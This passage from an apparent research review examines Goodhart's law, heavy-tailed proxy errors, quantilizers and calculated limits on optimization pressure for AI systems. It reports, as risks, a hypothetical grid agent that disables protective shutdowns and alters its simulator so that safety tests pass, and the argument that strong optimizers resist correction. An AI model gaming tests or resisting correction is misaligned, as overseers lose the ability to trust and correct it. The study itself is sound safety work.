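Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that training a model on an objective does not produce a model that satisfies it, although they think this is commonly assumed and rarely examined. They attribute this to three errors. A network of limited size cannot represent the ideal behaviour exactly. Its training data are only a sample of the situations it will meet. And developers have limited computing power, so they stop training before the network has found its best settings. The model would satisfy its objective only if all three errors were zero, which never happens in practice.

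The error from limited data is the most worrying, because it changes what the system learns to pursue. Suppose developers train a painting robot on photographs of well-painted pink cars, all taken on sunny days. The robot may learn that a good result is a bright photograph, and on a dull day it might point floodlights at the car instead of adding another coat of paint. The other two errors only make the system fall short of its objective, which a mild optimizer is designed to do. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early or restricting a model's size as ways to limit optimization, so two of their three errors are partly safeguards.

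The objective also has flaws before training starts, because it is only a proxy. Developers often use a reward model, which is itself a network trained on human judgements, so it has the same three errors. People also disagree about what counts as truthful or ethical, and experiments find inconsistencies in a single person's choices, so there may be no complete function to write down. Maier and colleagues conclude, much as Heitzig does, that pure maximization is bound to fail.

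Even if every objective is imperfect, one might still be good enough to lift the limit. School exams and sales targets are imperfect proxies, but many are useful. The danger depends on how large the errors are among the options a system selects when it optimizes hard.

### Light and heavy tails

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a proxy score as the true value plus an error. How stricter selection affects the true value depends largely on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

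Suppose half of all paint jobs are good and worth 5 points to the owner, while the rest are bad and worth nothing. An inspector scores each job at its worth plus an error that is always positive. If the error has a light tail, the chance that it is at least *x* points halves each time *x* rises by one, so an error of 20 or more occurs about once in a million jobs. If it has a heavy tail, that chance is 1/*x*², so one of 20 or more occurs once in 400 jobs.

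| Lowest score accepted | Share of accepted jobs that are good (light tail) | Share of accepted jobs that are good (heavy tail) |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 97% | 97% |
| 10 | 97% | 80% |
| 20 | 97% | 64% |
| 100 | 97% | 53% |

To score 20, a good job needs an error of 15 and a bad job needs an error of 20. With the light tail, the smaller error is 32 times as likely, so nearly every job that passes is good. With the heavy tail, it is less than twice as likely. When the inspector demands a score of 100, which takes about 13 bits of optimization pressure with the heavy tail, almost every high score comes from a huge error, and the five points for a good job hardly matter.

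El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove the same pattern for true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. With an exponential error, like the light tail above, the true value rises and then levels off. With a heavy-tailed error, it rises, then falls back to where it would have been with no optimization. If the true value and the error both follow bell curves, the proxy becomes less informative so slowly that it remains useful under very strong selection. When the true value also has a heavy tail, because a few options are enormously good, the proxy works well as long as the error's tail is lighter.

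Falling back to 50% wastes the effort but leaves the owner no worse off than choosing at random. Optimization does worse than that only if bad options tend to have larger errors. Suppose the chance of a large error falls as 1/*x*³ for good jobs and 1/*x*² for bad ones. Then about 99% of the jobs that score 100 or more are bad. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the true value can fall without limit in a case like this, even if the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value. Such a link is easy to imagine in practice, since a plan that tampers with the inspector's camera is bad and can inflate its score more than any honest job could.

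### Where more optimization becomes harmful

A close match between the proxy and the true objective in ordinary cases is little help in predicting where harm begins. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb based on the correlation between the two. With a correlation of 0.9, it would be unwise to select more narrowly than roughly the top half of options, or about one bit of optimization pressure. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, or just under three bits. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

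The rule isn't reliable, because harm starts at very different points in their own examples. In two of them, the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the true value's, which gives a correlation above 0.99999. Harm starts at about 8 bits when the true value has an upper limit, and at about 22 bits when it has a heavy tail that is still lighter than the error's. A developer who knew only the correlation could not tell which case applied, and the second allows selection about 16,000 times as narrow.

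Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine cases in which the error depends on the true value. When the two follow a joint bell curve and the true value varies more than the error, optimizing the score still raises the true value. If the true value has a variance of 4, the error has a variance of 1 and they are uncorrelated, about 80% of each extra point of score is a gain in true value. A negative correlation raises that share and a positive one lowers it.

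In their heavy-tailed example, large errors occur mostly when the true value is close to its minimum of zero, so strong selection drives the true value towards zero. Surprisingly, this happens faster when the error's tail is lighter. Raising an already high threshold tenfold cuts the expected true value about a hundredfold if the chance of a large error falls as 1/*x*², but about a thousandfold if it falls as 1/*x*³. Maier and colleagues read the earlier results as suggesting that the outcome depends mainly on whether the error or the true value has the heavier tail. This example shows that it can also depend on which options have the large errors.

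Maier and colleagues think that harmful over-optimization is a "plausible default" for general-purpose systems, because a proxy for complicated human preferences leaves many features of the outcome unconstrained. Their claim is a judgement about which case is typical, and there is some evidence on that question.

Developers can train a language model to score well on a reward model while limiting its KL divergence from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this limit may not help if the reward has a heavy tail. Suppose one answer in a million from the original model has an inflated score of 1,000 or more. A new model that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10, but its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.12 bits, because the rest of its behaviour hasn't changed. If one answer in a trillion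 has an inflated score of a million, giving such answers once in 100,000 times raises the average by the same amount, with a KL divergence of about 0.0002 bits. The model's real quality need not improve at all. A quantilizer limits this more tightly, because it can make an answer at most 1/*q* times as common. The 10,000-fold increase in the first example would be possible only if *q* were 1 in 10,000 or less.

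Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for errors that are light-tailed and independent of quality. In that case, loosening the KL limit keeps improving real quality. They then tested two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random and generated texts and searching for texts with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, which counts against the pessimistic default for these two models. But they caution that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality, and later sources of reward may have heavier tails.

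Heavier tails seem more likely when a system can change the world that its proxy was built to measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever they have already seen. The proxy underestimated this effect, but its correlation with the user's real satisfaction was 0.8. Out of 100,000 candidate algorithms, the one with the best proxy score reached a real satisfaction of 986, while the highest real satisfaction of any candidate was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this as a suggestive example, not as proof that such failures are common.

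Capping the proxy is only a partial remedy. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the failure they describe. But even if no score can exceed 1, a plan that scores 1 and does a million points of damage has an error of 1,000,001, so the distribution of errors has the same tail as the distribution of possible damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise a similar possibility, which they call speculative.

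### A limit without a location

Maier and colleagues conclude that general-purpose systems need "a principled limit on optimization pressure", because nobody can locate in advance the point where more optimization becomes harmful. They suggest stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, but they cannot say where to stop without knowing that point. In the two examples with a correlation above 0.99999, a limit of 15 bits would be safe in one and well into the harmful range in the other. If the harm could begin anywhere, only doing no optimization at all is certain to be safe.

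Maier and colleagues think developers may not be able to find the harmful point by going slightly past it and turning back. They argue that a system with almost any goal does better if it keeps running, gains resources and avoids correction, so strong optimization favours these behaviours. Developers cannot reliably forbid them, because the ban would be one more imperfect objective. A system that passed the harmful point could then prevent people from turning it back.

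The argument depends heavily on the claim that capable systems will generally seek power and resist intervention. Developers can find a workable limit by trial and error if harm appears gradually and people can still intervene, but not if the system starts to resist as soon as its goal goes wrong. Some philosophers dispute this claim, and the results about tails don't settle it because they concern average scores, not whether people stay in control.

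A limit could be based on something easier to establish than the tail of the proxy's error. Taylor's bound requires only evidence that ordinary behaviour does little harm on average, and a guarantee of the proxy's accuracy could also determine how hard a system may optimize. Maier and colleagues also say that their conclusion depends on there being no mathematical description of the gap between the proxy and the true objective. If someone produced one, their argument would no longer rule out lifting the limit. The argument therefore supports Gillen's stopgap at least as well as Heitzig's permanent ban, unless they are also right that human goals can never be expressed formally.

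### How much a safe objective has to contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, attempt to measure the difficulty in bits of information. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how they come about. Such an objective can reward an agent for curing cancer even when nobody knows how. Their result does not cover objectives that reward imitating human actions, since these are not consequentialist.

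In the model, the designers send the agent a message about what they want, and the agent turns it into a proxy that stays fixed from then on. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the course of action with the highest expected proxy score.

To define a catastrophe, they compare two ways of acting in ignorance. An *uninformed policy* contains no information about either the environment or the designers' wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless and leaves the world much as it was. They call the best average result of such a policy the *contemporary value*.

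A superintelligent robot that maximized an arbitrary objective, such as the score that another untrained network gives to its camera images, would rearrange the world to produce whatever images scored highest. The result would almost certainly be terrible for people. The primordial value is the best average result from an objective that contains no information. They expect it to be close to zero on a scale where the contemporary value is much higher. The *safety threshold* is a level chosen between the two, and they count anything below it as catastrophic.

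Their practical example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. An agent acting at random would hardly get any change accepted. A highly capable agent told to reduce outages and pass simulated safety tests might loosen the settings that trigger protective shutdowns, because those shutdowns cause most outages, and then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. The grid would then be at risk of a catastrophic blackout. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually correct any particular failure once they know about it, but they think there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance.

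The last definition is the *attainability* of an outcome, which is the highest probability that a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. An outcome in the model can be as detailed as a complete record of every request, sensor reading and test result on the grid. The attainability of any one such record is tiny, because it depends on the weather, the customers and much else that the agent doesn't control.

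Their Theorem 1 states that, if the maximizing agent's average result is to reach the safety threshold, then

bits about the true objective in the proxy ≥ (1/*p*) × KL(*v*, *e*).

Here *p* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, *v* is the safety threshold, and *e* is the primordial term, meaning the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results behind it. KL(*v*, *e*) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability *v* and one that lands heads with probability *e*:

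KL(*v*, *e*) = *v* log₂(*v*/*e*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *e*)).

In a simplified case of the formula, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the agent goes down a list of outcomes ranked by the proxy until it finds one it can attain. If each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the agent will pass about a billion entries before it stops. The designers don't know where it will stop, so they have to make safe outcomes common throughout roughly the first billion entries. In the formula, the KL term is the information needed per entry, and 1/*p* is the number of entries.

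### Putting numbers into the theorem

With a safety threshold of 0.5 and a primordial term of 0.01, the KL term is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or about 2.33 bits. Dividing by an attainability of one in a billion gives about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes.

290 megabytes is a lot of information about human wishes, but it is not prohibitive. At roughly one bit per letter of English, it would fill about 4,000 long books. Developers already train models on far more text than that, though most of it contains little information about what people want. The bound is also only a minimum, so the theorem doesn't rule out a safe objective of that size, but it doesn't show that 290 megabytes would be enough.

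Marklund and colleagues reach a much larger figure for their grid agent. They estimate that specifying a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of them. For the theorem to give a result that large, safe outcomes must be far rarer than the figures above assume:

| Primordial term | Bits needed per outcome | Minimum size of the objective |
|---|---|---|
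| 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 290 megabytes |
| 1 in a million | 9.0 | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 165 | 21 gigabytes |
| 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion | 8 trillion | a billion terabytes |

All the rows use a threshold of 0.5 and an attainability of one in a billion. The minimum grows very slowly as safe outcomes become rarer, because it depends on the logarithm of the primordial term. Even if only one outcome in 10¹⁰⁰ were safe, the minimum would fit on a cheap memory stick. A safe objective is out of reach only in the last row, where safe outcomes are astronomically rare. That rarity isn't absurd if an outcome is a terabyte of raw data, since almost every possible file of that size is meaningless noise. But the theorem doesn't account for the fact that people don't care about most of the details in such a file.

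### Whether lessons carry over between outcomes

Theorem 1 assumes that the true value of each outcome is independent of every other, so the agent can learn nothing about one outcome from another. If the designers told the agent that a blackout on Monday would be terrible, it would still not know whether a blackout on Tuesday would be bad. Real preferences about different outcomes are often related, and reward models are useful only because what they learn about some outcomes applies to others. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

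They deal with part of it in Theorem 2, which groups outcomes into kinds. All outcomes of one kind have the same value, the agent knows in advance which outcomes belong together, and what it learns about one kind reveals nothing about another. The formula stays the same, except that *p* becomes the chance that a capable agent could bring about *some* outcome of a given kind. If that chance is one in a thousand for the most attainable kind, the minimum falls from 290 megabytes to 290 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph.

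Marklund and colleagues doubt that grouping helps this much, arguing that similar outcomes are probably about equally attainable. In a deterministic world, if the outcomes of a kind are either all attainable or all unattainable, the whole kind is no more attainable than any single member, and the factor of a billion remains.

This assumption seems wrong for the grid. An exact record of the year is unattainable mostly because of details that nobody cares about, such as the second at which a customer switches on a kettle. Another record with slightly different timings may be attainable, and people would value the two equally. A capable agent could bring about "a year with few outages and no serious accidents" in most circumstances, even though it could hardly ever produce a given record of such a year.

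Theorem 2 assumes, however, that the agent already knows which differences matter to people, and working that out also takes information. An agent that grouped outcomes badly might treat a year without outages the same as a year with disabled safety systems. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment to future work, so the theorem doesn't yet establish how much information a realistic safe objective would need.

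Theorem 1 also assumes that what the designers want is unrelated to what is attainable. But the world contains a lot of evidence about what people want, because people have spent thousands of years arranging it to suit themselves.

### A little optimization and too much

If a proxy contains too little information to be safe under full maximization, it may still be useful under a limit. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. Their agent starts from an equal mixture of the best uninformed policies and chooses a new mixture that maximizes

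*λ* × expected proxy score − KL divergence from the starting mixture.

The number *λ* sets the optimization pressure. At zero, the agent keeps the starting mixture of policies. As *λ* rises, the agent favors high-scoring policies more strongly, multiplying each policy's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. When *λ* is 1, a one-point advantage over another policy multiplies the odds between them by about 2.7.

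Theorem 3 states that, however few bits the designers can communicate, some proxy that fits within that limit and some *λ* above zero let the agent do better on average than any uninformed policy. This requires only that some of the starting policies are sometimes better than others by the true objective. The proof uses a proxy that is a faint copy of the true objective plus random noise. It shows that the average result starts to rise as soon as *λ* rises above zero, and rises faster when the starting policies differ more in true value.

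The improvement may be tiny. Suppose one of two policies is worth 0.6 and the other 0.4, and the proxy ranks the better one higher only 51% of the time. If the agent makes the higher-ranked policy twice as likely as the other, its average result rises from 0.5 to about 0.5007. The theorem doesn't establish how large the gain can be or which *λ* is best, and it doesn't guarantee any gain if the proxy's errors are systematic. It gives theoretical support to mild optimization in general but, like the argument from tails, it doesn't determine where developers should set the limit.

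### Objectives fixed in advance

Marklund and colleagues claim that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces, but their theorems concern an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and chooses the best plan according to its proxy. They are more cautious in their conclusion, because developers usually stop training early and deploy a model whose settings no longer change. Such a model isn't explicitly maximizing anything while people use it, though it may still behave as though it were. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when such models are safe to future work.

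The objective in Theorem 1 is also fixed before the agent learns anything about its environment. The factor of a billion arises because the designers have to prepare for every environment the agent might encounter. If they could wait until the agent had found out what was attainable and then judge those options, they would have to deal with only one environment. In the simplified case with a ranked list, the minimum for a single choice would fall from 2.3 billion bits to 2.3 bits.

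Marklund and colleagues suggest this kind of continual updating as a possible solution. People could give feedback as they watch the agent act, the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of, and it could learn from its surroundings what people want. Existing methods for updating objectives may not do this well enough. At a minimum, people would have to recognize a bad option before the agent carried it out, and the agent would have to avoid influencing their judgement, unlike the recommendation algorithm that changed its user's tastes. Marklund and colleagues leave open when updating would prevent a catastrophe, and a permanent limit is necessary only if updating can never do so reliably.

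## Setting the limit by the quality of the objective

People can improve a proxy while a system is in use, so developers could loosen a limit on optimization as fast as the proxy improves, instead of keeping it forever or lifting it on a set date. Gillen's post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes a way to calculate the limit from the proxy's reliability. With a limit set this way, a developer who wants a stronger system has to improve the proxy first, and if the proxy never improves, the limit never changes, as Heitzig would want.

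### How much optimization a proxy can support

Taylor had already proved a simpler version of Gillen's result in *Another view of quantilizers*. She assumes the designers know only that the proxy's score differs from the true value by at most *k* on average over the base distribution. Such a proxy can still be wildly wrong about a few rare options. Taylor then looks for the way of choosing that gives the best result if the errors fall where they do the most damage.

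In that worst case the proxy never underrates an option, because an underrated option would turn out better than expected. Its errors are all overestimates, which are never negative and average at most *k*, like the hidden costs in the basic quantilizer bound. The best way to choose is therefore a quantilizer, and the proxy overrates the quantilizer's choices by at most *k*/*q* on average. If no quantilizer can guarantee a better result than doing nothing, the agent should do nothing.

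Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the designers can tolerate an average error of *T* in the options the system chooses. They need *k*/*q* to be no more than *T*, so

smallest acceptable *q* = *k*/*T*.

Halving the proxy's average error halves the smallest acceptable *q*, which allows one more bit of optimization pressure. With *T* at 0.1, the average error and the allowed optimization pressure are related as follows.

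| Average error of the proxy | Smallest acceptable *q* | Optimization pressure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | none |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 3.3 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million | 20 bits |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 in a billion | 30 bits |

Thirty bits means picking the best of about a billion options, which is not a large search for a computer. The tolerance also covers only a single decision, so a system that makes many decisions needs a proxy with an even smaller error.

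An example shows why the bound cannot be tighter. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely methods of painting a car, and the proxy scores 999 of them correctly. The last one ruins the car and is worth 0, but the proxy gives it 1, the highest score. The proxy's average error across all the methods is 0.001. A maximizer ruins the car every time. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 picks at random from the ten highest-scoring methods, so it ruins the car one time in ten, and its average error is 0.1, which equals the bound.

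With a fixed tolerance, the designers use the whole improvement in the proxy for more optimization. An agent that sets its own *q* to get the best guaranteed result would use only part of it that way. In the earlier case of a hundred painting methods with scores from 0.01 to 1.00, when the average error is at most 0.01, the best guarantee comes from picking among the top fourteen. If the error falls to a quarter of that, it comes from picking among the top seven. The agent uses one extra bit of optimization where a fixed tolerance would have allowed two, and the most it can lose to errors falls by half, from 0.071 to 0.036.

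### Gillen's formula

Taylor's proxy gives each option a single score, while Gillen's gives each *policy* (a whole way of behaving) a probability distribution, φ, over the true values it might have. For example, φ might put the value of a familiar painting method between 0.7 and 0.8 and spread the value of an unfamiliar one over the whole scale. If the designers completely trusted φ, the system could simply maximize the average value, but they don't, so they also need a measure of how reliable φ is.

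That measure is a loss, −log φ(*V*), where *V* is a policy's true value. The loss is small when φ put a lot of weight near the true value and large when it put almost none there. Designers can test φ on scored examples that they kept out of its training, and so find a number *B* such that

average loss over ordinary behaviour ≤ *B*.

The loss can be negative, which the basic quantilizer bound does not allow, so Gillen adds a constant *C*, just large enough to prevent that. The bound then gives

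average loss under the system + *C* ≤ (*B* + *C*)/*q*.

Suppose φ is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02 for every painting method, and the true values scatter as the curve predicts. The typical error over ordinary behaviour is then 0.02. The inequality allows a typical error of 0.04 in what the system chooses when *q* is 0.25, and 0.2 when *q* is 0.01. In this case the allowed error grows only with the square root of 1/*q*, because the loss penalizes large, confident mistakes much more heavily than an average distance does.

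The last step sets the limit. For each way of choosing among policies, the agent finds the possible true objective, among those consistent with the inequality, that would give its choices the lowest average value, and treats that average as their guaranteed value. It then adopts the way of choosing with the highest guaranteed value. As *q* falls, the agent's choices score higher on the proxy, but more objectives become consistent with the inequality, including some that rate those choices very badly. The best compromise between these effects determines *q*, so nobody has to pick it by hand.

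The result is often a quantilizer, but not always. If φ is too uncertain for the policies at the very top of the ranking, the agent leaves them out and draws from just below them. Under Taylor's assumption, the top policies always stay in.

Gillen had only worked through toy examples, and he lists several difficulties. If φ is very confident about even one policy, *C* becomes large and the bound much looser. He wanted a faster way to find the worst case. A system trained to optimize mildly might also learn to look milder in training than it is.

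For long plans, where separate limits on each step can multiply, he suggested that the system work out the right distribution over whole plans, draw the first step from it, and then draw each later step given the steps before. The limit would then apply jointly to two steps that are dangerous only together. A commenter doubted that this solves the problem, because it requires breaking the distribution into steps exactly, which may rarely be possible.

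### Measuring the error

The exchange rate makes a better proxy valuable, but someone has to show that it is better. By the same arithmetic as for rare failures, testers need to check about 3,000 randomly drawn options and find no errors to certify an average error below 0.001. To certify an average error below one in ten billion, they need about 30 billion such checks. Each extra bit of optimization pressure doubles the number of checks needed.

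The checks also rely on human judgement. If the judges misjudge one case in a hundred by the full width of the scale, comparing the objective with their verdicts cannot show that its average error is much below 0.01, however many cases they see. With *T* at 0.1, that limits the system to 3.3 bits.

Designers who have no spare examples can use bounds from learning theory, but these are often loose. Gillen cites a bound of about 16% on the error rate of a network that reads handwritten digits, when the real rate is about 1.8%. A developer who relied on the bound would set the limit about three bits lower than the network's real accuracy justifies.

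Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, arrive at nearly the same exchange rate by a different route. They ask how far developers should let a language model move from its original behaviour when they have *M* comparisons between pairs of answers. In their model, the true values of the answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain in true value is at most

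σ√(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *K* is the permitted KL divergence from the original model and *p* is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the second term, moving further from the original model cannot raise this ceiling. They conclude that *K* should grow in step with log *M*, which means about one more bit for each doubling of the data.

The gains grow slowly. If *p* is close to 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40%. To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a much larger reward model in place of human judges. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 99.0% for log *M* and 57% for *M* itself. The results clearly support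 slow growth but do little to settle its exact form. They are also weak evidence about hidden harms, since quality was measured only by the large model.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that the best setting for its own limit on optimization also depended on the quality of the reward model. A setting that was too strict kept the reward model accurate but could make the trained model's answers worse.

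A developer could apply Taylor's version to a language model by sampling *N* answers and keeping the one with the highest score. This makes any answer at most *N* times as likely, so the average error grows by at most a factor of *N*. With an average error of 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.1, the developer could draw up to 100 answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a similar guarantee, which depends on the number of draws, the reward model's average error and how much probability the original model gives to good answers.

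Predicting the benefit of even a little optimization may be harder. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses ratings of a model's ordinary answers to predict how much people would gain from optimizing a proxy. The paper checks its predictions only within a small distance of the original model, and keeping the better of two answers usually goes beyond that distance. Of 2,101 results from keeping the best of 2 to 64 answers, only four fell within it. The predictions may still be right further out, but the ratings of ordinary answers do not establish this.

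### Accurate on average and accurate everywhere

*Uniform accuracy* limits the proxy's error on every option the system could choose, however rare. It removes the need for a limit on optimization. Write *U* for the proxy score and *V* for the true value, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. Let *a* be the option with the highest proxy score and *b* the option that is really best. Then

*V*(*a*) ≥ *U*(*a*) − ε ≥ *U*(*b*) − ε ≥ *V*(*b*) − 2ε.

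The middle step holds because *a* has the highest proxy score, and the other two hold because the proxy is never off by more than ε. A perfect maximizer's choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best option, however many options it searches.

A better average score does not provide this guarantee. The proxy that is wrong only about the method that ruins the car has a tenth of the average error of a proxy that is off by 0.01 on every method, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. But a maximizer using the first proxy ruins the car, while a maximizer using the second loses at most 0.02. Testers who checked 100 of the 1,000 methods at random would have a 90% chance of missing the bad one and reporting that the first proxy had no errors.

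A proxy that is accurate on average must be somewhat accurate for common options. If its average error is at most *k*, its error on an option with probability *d* under the base distribution is at most *k*/*d*. With *k* at 0.001, the error is at most 0.1 for an option that people choose one time in 100. For an option that people choose one time in a million, the limit is 1,000, which has no effect on a scale from 0 to 1, and a maximizer searches among these rare options.

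Designers who mean to keep a limit also cannot set it by the size of the proxy's largest error alone. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies for a system with five possible outputs, each of which overrates some output by as much as 0.9. When the overrated outputs were poor and rare, optimization first raised the true value to about 0.67, then lowered it to about 0.40. When the largest error was on an output that was already common, optimization lowered the true value from the start, so mild optimization does not protect against common errors, just as it does not protect against common harms.

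*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measures the proxy's accuracy in a way that lets the limit on optimization disappear smoothly as the proxy improves. It treats the proxy and the true objective as directions in a space of possible behaviours and measures the angle θ between them. If the angle is zero, the two rank all behaviours identically and maximizing the proxy is safe. Otherwise, training moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches the edge of what the agent can do, then slides along that edge. The proxy score still rises there, but more slowly, and the true value may fall.

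Their rule is to stop when the proxy's rate of increase per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its maximum. If the designers know that θ is at most 30 degrees, they stop when the rate falls below half its maximum. At 10 degrees they can continue until it falls below about 17%, and at zero they never have to stop. Below the threshold, the agent is moving at an angle of more than 90° − θ to the proxy, so at least one objective within θ of the proxy must be getting worse.

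Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. Without the rule, the true value rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented this every time, but it reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment. The reduction tended to be smaller when the angle was small. Most experiments did not need the rule, so much of the lost reward came from applying it unnecessarily. If the real angle is larger than the designers believe, the result can be as bad as full optimization.

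### Objections

One commenter on Gillen's post pointed out that almost any way of restraining an agent is optimal for some worst-case problem, so a proof that a method is optimal is only weak evidence for using it. Designers have to decide which worst case resembles the errors they face. Gillen agreed, and thought his contribution was to argue for one problem, getting the most value without selecting for overestimates, and to show that designers could solve it without guessing a number.

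Taylor's quantilizer guards against errors whose plain average is small over ordinary behaviour. The commenter's example, an agent that maximizes its score minus its KL divergence from ordinary behaviour, guards against errors *e* for which the average of exp(*e*) is small. Suppose scores have no upper limit and the proxy overrates one policy in 1,000 by 20. The average error is only 0.02, but the average of exp(*e*) is about 485,000. The KL penalty therefore offers a useful guarantee only if designers can rule out rare, very large errors. This fits Kwa and colleagues' finding that KL limits can fail when errors have heavy tails.

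Another commenter said it is tempting to keep loosening the limit because each small step does little extra harm. In the example with 1,000 painting methods, moving from the best ten to the best five raises the chance of ruining the car from 10% to 20%. The first car painted under the looser limit would still have an 80% chance of looking fine.

Gillen hoped that people would be less tempted to change a calculated limit. He also argued that the harm from the proxy's errors should stay constant as the proxy improves, because the formula allows more optimization only when the proxy can support it. But he conceded that his version still holds back a system's abilities in a way that people will be tempted to bypass. He quotes an Arbital passage on how this might happen, in which programmers exempt some cases that seem safe and the system's search then finds the flaws in their definition of a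 safe case.

Calculating the limit also creates a less visible way to loosen it. A developer who would never change *q* directly could report an average error of 0.0005 where a stricter test would have found 0.001, and so justify slightly more optimization. Goodhart's law would then apply to the test of the proxy too. This is a reason to have the error measured by someone who does not benefit from a stronger system.

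*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a class of methods that adjust a model's answers as people use it, the true value changes direction at most once as optimization increases. Developers using these methods could therefore set the limit more simply, by loosening it until the true value began to fall and then going back one step. This works only if they can measure the true value reliably at every step and reverse a fall.

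The remaining objection is that designers measure accuracy only on ordinary behaviour. Gillen lists this among the most important unsolved problems with his approach. People can score only outcomes they can evaluate, and the bound gives little useful information about situations that never occur in the training examples. If people had scored thousands of jobs in which painters dried the car in a hot oven, and none of the cars was electric, the proxy's average error over those jobs could be tiny without the designers knowing whether the heat would damage an electric car's battery. They would have to rely on assumptions about how closely the new case resembles the old ones.

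Gillen accepts that his limit will severely restrict systems until people have much better ways to teach them values. For low levels of optimization, he thinks scoring outcomes by hand may be enough. For unfamiliar situations, he suggests designers might need an extremely good understanding of the assumptions built into the learning algorithm before training, or of the internal concepts that the learned objective uses.

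## Whether effort is better spent on the objective

Gillen would restrict systems until people have better ways to teach them values. Other researchers would work on those better ways from the start, because a good enough objective would need little or no restriction.

### Definitions that survive optimization

Wentworth's case in *Why Agent Foundations?* rests on an example about secure electronics. Engineers design a device so that the faint radio signal it gives off has zero correlation with the secrets inside. But correlation only measures straight-line relationships. If the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the signal is the secret squared, the correlation is zero, yet anyone who receives a 0 knows the secret is also 0. An adversary who tries enough statistical tests will find a leak like this one.

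Suppose the engineers instead make the *mutual information* zero, which means that receiving the signal does not change the probability of any secret. Then no adversary, however clever, can learn anything about the secret from the signal. In the example, the mutual information is 0.92 bits out of the 1.58 bits in the secret, so engineers who calculated it would have seen the leak.

Wentworth calls a definition of this kind a concept's *True Name*, a mathematical formulation that still matches the concept when someone optimizes against it very hard. He thinks many people have never come across a proxy that holds up, and so believe that every proxy must eventually fail. He would like a True Name for human values, for something that points to them, or for a substitute such as *corrigibility*, a system's willingness to let people correct it. He would also like True Names for "goal" and "optimizer",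 so that people could inspect a trained system to see whether it had learned a goal they never intended.

This explains why his programme asks such abstract questions. In the comments on *Why Agent Foundations?*, he compares the programme to the search for a definition of force in 1665. Physicists came to trust their definition because force equals mass times acceleration in every experiment, and they could not have discovered that without good definitions of mass and acceleration. Similarly, defining what Alice wants when she wants an apple requires an account of how something in her head corresponds to a real apple.

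People sometimes solve such problems without a definition. Competition and reputation produced good nails long before anyone had a theory of markets. Wentworth answers that people also got markets and codes wrong many times before getting them right, often disastrously, and that an AI system with a flawed objective may look fine until it is too late to try again.

One commenter objected that the mutual information of a physical device will never be exactly zero, and that nobody could confirm it if it were. Wentworth replied that an approximation does no harm if it is close everywhere, which is the argument for uniform accuracy. Another commenter pointed out that a device can leak through a channel the engineers never thought of, such as its vibrations. With the right definition, they know what to look for, but they can't rule out leaks through channels missing from their model. This commenter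 thought the strategy fails if it is meant to withstand unlimited optimization, but that any sound argument that a system is safe still needs exact definitions.

Wentworth's example shows that some concepts have robust definitions. It gives much less reason to think that human welfare has one, and Heitzig doubts that it does. An exact theory can also be hard to use. Physicists knew the laws behind protein folding for decades, but predicting protein shapes well took a trained network, AlphaFold.

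### Why Google DeepMind prefers better oversight

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out how Google DeepMind would prevent severe harm from very capable AI. Shah, Irpan and colleagues find it plausible that such systems will exist by 2030, so they prefer methods that fit current training practice, even if other methods that may arrive too late would offer stronger guarantees. They would work on the objective mainly through *amplified oversight*, in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems. If people catch more bad behaviour this way, training can penalize more of it.

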